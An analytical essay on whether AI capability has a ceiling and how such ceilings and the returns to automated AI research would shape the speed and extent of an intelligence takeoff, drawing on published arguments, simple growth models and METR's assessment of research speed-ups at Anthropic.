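*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each of the 372 results OpenAI released in October took only $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made no reportable progress on more than 90% of them. Some of those may be impossible to settle, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But nothing suggests that this is true of most of them.

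### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

The broadest claim about task limits is that general intelligence requires something no computer can learn. Landgrebe and Smith first made this claim in a 2022 book and defend it again in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that people, societies and most of nature are complex systems that never settle into stable patterns, so a machine that learns from past data will fail when the future differs from the past.

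Their central concept is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time equals the average over many cases at one moment. They take a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 20 rounds, the average over all players is 2.65 times the starting amount, while the typical player has about a third of what they started with. Someone who studied only the averages would badly misjudge their own likely result.

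One objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They answer that nobody could obtain the necessary equations or measure the state of about 10²⁶ particles. They add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. They are probably right about the measurements. But a simulation that followed one possible course of a human mind would be as intelligent as a person, even if it couldn't predict what anyone else would do.

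AI does not need a model of the brain. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without using any human games. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the brain responds well to new situations without preparation, even though they claim nobody can model those situations mathematically. If the brain can act well without a complete model of its surroundings, they need a separate reason why a machine could not.

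Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail tests whose material is new, withheld from training and continually renewed, because they think a machine cannot handle text unlike anything it was trained on. They rightly point out that high scores on older tests often came partly from models having seen the answers. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped reporting results on a standard programming test partly for this reason.

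Proofs of open problems pass this test, since no training text contained them. On 20 November, six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper, an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that their argument doesn't cover mathematics, because it is what they call a logic system, which equations can describe.

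Forecasting concerns wars, elections and markets, which are the kind of system Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, and the answers don't exist when the models make their predictions. The Metaculus tournament therefore comes close to the test they ask for, and AI went from far behind the professionals to roughly level with them in about a year. The unpredictability they describe is real, but it limits human forecasters too. Their best remaining evidence comes from Hong's tests at Epoch AI, which found that models still do poorly at open-ended work that calls for judgement. This weakness could be the permanent barrier they expect, but models also used to fail at mathematical research.

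### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests a way to compare such tasks in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. Amodei proposes similarly asking how much better a task would go with more intelligence, and what else limits it once intelligence is plentiful. More intelligence may help little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

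How much extra ability helps depends on the starting level. More skill would have helped a chess program of the 1980s a great deal, but it would hardly help the best program today. The benefit also depends on what else is available. The formula for chaotic systems implies that cleverer analysis of the same weather data soon stops helping, but a mind that invents a cheaper sensor can extend the forecast by a few days.

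Amodei lists several things that can hold back even a very intelligent system, including slow experiments, missing data, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, for example, he expects even a very powerful AI to predict only slightly further ahead than people with computers can now. But he thinks these limits will matter most at first, and that AI will later find ways around many of them, though not around physical laws. For example, an AI that cannot forecast next month's rain could still breed a drought-resistant crop.

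## What ceilings imply for the speed and extent of takeoff

AI that can do AI research can work on its own limits. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research improves the software again. This loop is behind I. J. Good's 1965 argument. Forecasters use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A ceiling on what software can achieve might make takeoff slow, or it might only limit how far a fast takeoff goes.

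### The loop with a fixed number of chips

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. If software efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles.

Take *r* = 1.2. Software efficiency then doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers. If they get twice as much done, the next doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. For any *r*,

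length of one doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* = 1.2, *n* doublings take

(1 − 0.891^*n*) / (1 − 0.891)

times as long as the first one. Two orders of magnitude are 6.6 doublings and take 4.9 first doubling times. Twelve orders of magnitude are 39.9 doublings and take only 9.1, so the last ten orders of magnitude go by faster than the first two.

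| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 100-fold gain | Time for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 11.4 first doubling times | 5,280 |
| 1 | the same | 6.6 | 39.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.1 | 3.4 |

If the first doubling takes a month, a loop with *r* = 0.8 still makes software 100 times as efficient within a year. A trillionfold gain would take it about 440 years, compared with nine months for a loop with *r* = 1.2.

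With *r* above 1 and no ceiling, the model reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, which is impossible, so something must stop the growth. If that is a hard ceiling, it has no effect until software reaches it. Takeoff lasts 4.9 times as long as the first doubling with a ceiling at 100-fold and 9.1 times as long with one at a trillionfold, but the two takeoffs are identical until one reaches the lower ceiling.

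### When research gets harder near the ceiling

Good ideas would probably run out gradually. Suppose instead that *r* starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain, reaching zero at the ceiling. The table compares a constant *r* with a near ceiling (a 100-fold gain) and a far one (a trillionfold gain). The unit of time is the first doubling time in the constant case.

| Gain in software efficiency | *r* stays at 1.2 | Far ceiling | Near ceiling |
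|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 32-fold | 4.0 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 100-fold | 4.9 | 5.9 | never quite reached |
| Millionfold | 8.2 | 54 | out of reach |

The near ceiling now slows progress almost from the beginning, so progress never accelerates even though *r* starts above 1. With this starting value of *r*, progress accelerates only if the ceiling is at least 400 times above the starting point.

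The far ceiling barely slows the first 100-fold gain, but it makes a millionfold gain take more than six times as long. Someone watching the first tenfold gain could tell the near ceiling from the far one, but could hardly tell the far one from no ceiling. Early progress is therefore good evidence of whether a ceiling is close, but not of how high a distant one is.

### Estimates of *r*

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the best-known case that this loop could outrun diminishing returns. It uses the history of human research to compare how quickly software improved with how quickly the effort behind it grew. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had estimated this ratio at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, so whether improvement outpaces effort depends on the kind of software.

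Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the value for AI as a whole at about 1. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research input, meaning staff and chips for experiments, also triples. Dividing the two growth rates gives

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Other estimates of efficiency growth in their review would change *r* a lot. One is tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1. Another, for the first stage of training the largest models, is 2.5-fold a year, which would make *r* about 0.8.

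The growth rate of research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total input is growing faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than these figures.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a similar conclusion about the earlier estimates. Those estimates give substantial probability to an *r* above 1 in vision, language models and reinforcement learning, but the data are weak and the models don't fit the problem well. An estimate from past data also covers only the progress researchers have already made, so it would be the same whether *r* was about to fall or would stay constant for another ten orders of magnitude.

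### How far software alone could go

Forecasts of the extent of takeoff therefore depend on separate guesses about the ceiling, such as the twelve orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for software. Eth and Davidson give general reasons to think the ceiling is far above the first AI systems able to replace human researchers. One is that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and being first is no reason to expect them to be near the maximum. The others, which Forethought's estimate also relies on, are the wide range of human ability and the small amount of computation a brain needs to learn. These are sensible arguments against a ceiling exactly at human level, but they don't show whether the possible gain is a thousandfold or a trillionfold.

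Davidson and Houlden combined guesses about the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling and the starting value of *r*, which they let fall as software approached the ceiling. They estimated about a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

In a comment on the work's LessWrong post, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author accepted that the range for the ceiling should have been much wider, with more probability on really dramatic takeoffs. A wider range would also make a low ceiling more likely, so it is unclear how the 60% figure would change.

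The two tables above help explain why the limit in the AI Futures Project's model usually has little effect on when AI reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence requires only the first few orders of magnitude, a ceiling far above it won't delay it. In the project's 2025 takeoff forecast, AI makes AI research 5 times as fast once it is superhuman at coding and about 2,000 times as fast by the time it is superintelligent. A ceiling that kept the multiplier below 2,000 would change that forecast.

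Software is also only one possible feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) adds another, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra money buys more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, but the result shows that the simulated feedback is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. A ceiling would still cut the growth short.

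### Are chips and experiments the bottleneck?

So far, doubling the number of AI researchers has doubled the work done. Critics of fast takeoff doubt this, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much research gets done when labour increases but the supply of chips doesn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

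| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.3 | 30 | none |

In the middle row, doubling the labour speeds up research by only 41%. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 1.78 / 1.41 = 1.26 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down. It would speed up only if *r* were above 2. In the top row, adding AI researchers can at most double the speed of research until someone adds chips.

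Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which row is right using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. In the first, labour replaces computation even more easily than in the bottom row. In the second, which accounts for the extra computation needed to test ideas at the scale of the best models as those models grow, labour can hardly replace computation at all.

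Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. According to a LessWrong summary of their paper, algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. This works if small experiments are informative. If developers can only learn what they need from experiments near the size of their largest models, they may use the saved compute to build bigger models and run no more experiments than before.

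AI could also ease the bottleneck by choosing experiments better. Suppose it learned as much from one experiment as human experts learn from two. That would have the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally to progress, research would go √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Such gains would have a limit, because answering any question takes some minimum amount of data.

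Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disagreement by estimating what the loop as a whole requires. They use an estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With *r* = 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual rise since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point, so each doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50%.

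On those numbers, AI progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, though, and say the return has been increasing lately.

They also describe how a real acceleration could turn out to be a "growth spurt". Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total computation falls from 1 to 0.505, so the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Some components also have low ceilings of their own. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A low ceiling on the parts of AI research that are easiest to automate could therefore end a takeoff even if the ceiling on intelligence is very high.

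A shortage of chips limits the speed of the loop, but we can infer little from it about how good AI can become. The supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so even in the top row's scenario in the table, AI could progress steadily to a distant ceiling. This would take years, whereas a software loop might take months.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet rejected fast takeoff in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, before he made the argument for a bound on learning discussed above. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He reasoned that if a better brain were enough, people with extremely high IQs would already be solving problems that nobody else can. He thought civilisation as a whole would build superhuman AI, since no person could do so alone, and that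 such an AI could not build its successor alone either.

He also pointed out that many systems, including science and the economy, improve themselves without exploding. When one part gets better, other parts become bottlenecks, and the result is "linear or sigmoidal improvement". In his view, science has advanced at a steady pace even though far more people now work on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Against the argument from high IQs, he wrote that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what other designs could do. He argued that the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was no evidence that humans couldn't build one. He added that no person could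 have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the best professionals, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

He answers the argument from bottlenecks by saying that people work around them, and that this is why world output has grown exponentially for so long. He agrees that physics limits any mind, but calls it a fallacy to treat whatever is bounded as harmless, since even a supernova has a finite temperature.

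Yudkowsky is convincing on IQ, and he is right that most of Chollet's other arguments would also have ruled out the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He is less convincing on bottlenecks. The world economy's exponential growth refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, but takeoff needs a growth rate that keeps rising, and the economy's growth rate has not kept rising over the past half-century.

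Yudkowsky also concedes a limit, guessing that AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast with the same computers might make progress only 50 times as fast. The middle row of the table above would give 32 times, so on this point his guess is close to what a moderate bottleneck would produce.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This would require sustained fast growth, and he doubts anyone has given enough evidence to expect it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up everything else, and physical resources run out. Large increases in computing power have also brought only modest, roughly linear gains in areas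 such as chess and weather forecasting.

His main example of ideas getting harder to find is computer chips. By an estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, keeping up Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But falling productivity alone doesn't stop the loop. Over about 43 years, the number of transistors doubled some 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times, so

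*r* ≈ 21 / 4.2 = 5

If chips could have designed chips with no other inputs, progress would have accelerated sharply even though each idea took more work than the last. The chip example therefore doesn't support Thorstad, though he may still be right about AI, because the value for AI software appears to be much lower.

Thorstad's other points are stronger against a trillionfold gain than against a hundredfold one, because a bottleneck has more chances to appear during the larger gain. In a note for METR (2026), two economists who worked on the Cunningham paper reviewed possible bottlenecks, including data, chips, experiments and skills too narrow to help elsewhere. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Thorstad could accept that, since his complaint is that nobody has shown such an acceleration to be likely.

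### From better AI to new technology

If the ceiling is far away and the loop runs fast, the immediate result is a very large number of excellent AI researchers. Some forecasters expect much more within a year or two. Ajeya Cotra, for example, thinks superhuman AIs would probably have developed molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft by then.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) separates two claims in forecasts like this. The first, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible, is that AI improves very quickly once it does all AI research. The second is that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing delaying such technologies. Almost nobody has studied the second claim, even though a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe no matter who does the work.

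Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI workers, and estimating how long the work would take. It found only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and concluded that the system's capacity could double in weeks. Engineering studies of this kind have sometimes been right long in advance, though Epoch AI acknowledges that it selected successful examples. In 1903, for instance, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space.

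Slow experiments or a low performance ceiling can limit how much superhuman AI improves a technology. AI research could take off quickly while medicine or construction changes slowly, so forecasts of superhuman AI and forecasts of a transformed world need separate evidence.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that the loop has started. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The central estimate of the speed-up was about twofold, but different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

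METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR said much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the middle row of the table above, that takes the square of the speed-up in labour:

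2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times

Keeping up the faster pace as ideas get harder to find takes even more help from AI, and Cotra guesses it takes about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report that they get about 12 times. If those reports are roughly right, progress has already doubled even though bottlenecks absorb most of what AI adds.

The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, who Mowshowitz notes had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz and Cotra both observe that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement, or even superintelligence, less than a year away. But a doubled pace doesn't establish that *r* is above 1, because automating more and more of the research raises the pace while the automation is under way, even in a loop that would fade once AI did all of it. A pace that kept rising without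 growth in chips or staff would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop, but Anthropic has been adding both.

The assessment is evidence against a ceiling just above the software of late 2025. If the earlier pace matched the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimated, twice that pace on the capability index means about 100-fold growth in a year. Larger training runs might account for four- or fivefold of that, which leaves roughly twentyfold for software. With a ceiling at 100-fold, progress should have slowed a lot by then, although wider use of AI researchers could have hidden part of the slowdown. The assessment can't distinguish a ceiling at 10,000-fold from one at a trillionfold.

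It also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Kinniment and colleagues found later that month that AI's abilities were becoming harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the skills needed to improve algorithms could advance rapidly while the skills that matter to the rest of the economy do not. A low ceiling on those broader economic skills would hardly show up in METR's numbers.

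### Four combinations of ceiling and returns

Even if the ceiling is close, AI could still improve a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a 100-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 30 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. If self-improvement starts with AI that already matches human researchers and levels off after a 100-fold gain, the resulting AI would still be well ahead of them.

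In the table, a "near" ceiling is about 100-fold above the software that starts the loop, and a "far" ceiling is many orders of magnitude above it. Returns are "high" if each software gain adds enough research effort to make the next gain come sooner, after accounting for limits on chips and experiments. For a near ceiling, the table gives the returns before the ceiling begins to reduce them.

| Ceiling | Returns | How takeoff starts | What to forecast |
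|---|---|---|---|
| Far | High | Each doubling comes faster than the last | AI far beyond the best humans within months or a few years, until returns fall or the ceiling stops it |
| Far | Low | A burst when AI takes over the research, then slower doublings | AI far beyond humans in the end, over years or decades, at a pace that depends mostly on new chips |
| Near | High | A quick first doubling, with little or no acceleration after it | A clear lead over humans that soon levels off, with later gains from more chips and copies |
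| Near | Low | Slow from the first doubling | A smaller lead that grows gradually, mainly through speed, copies and more chips |
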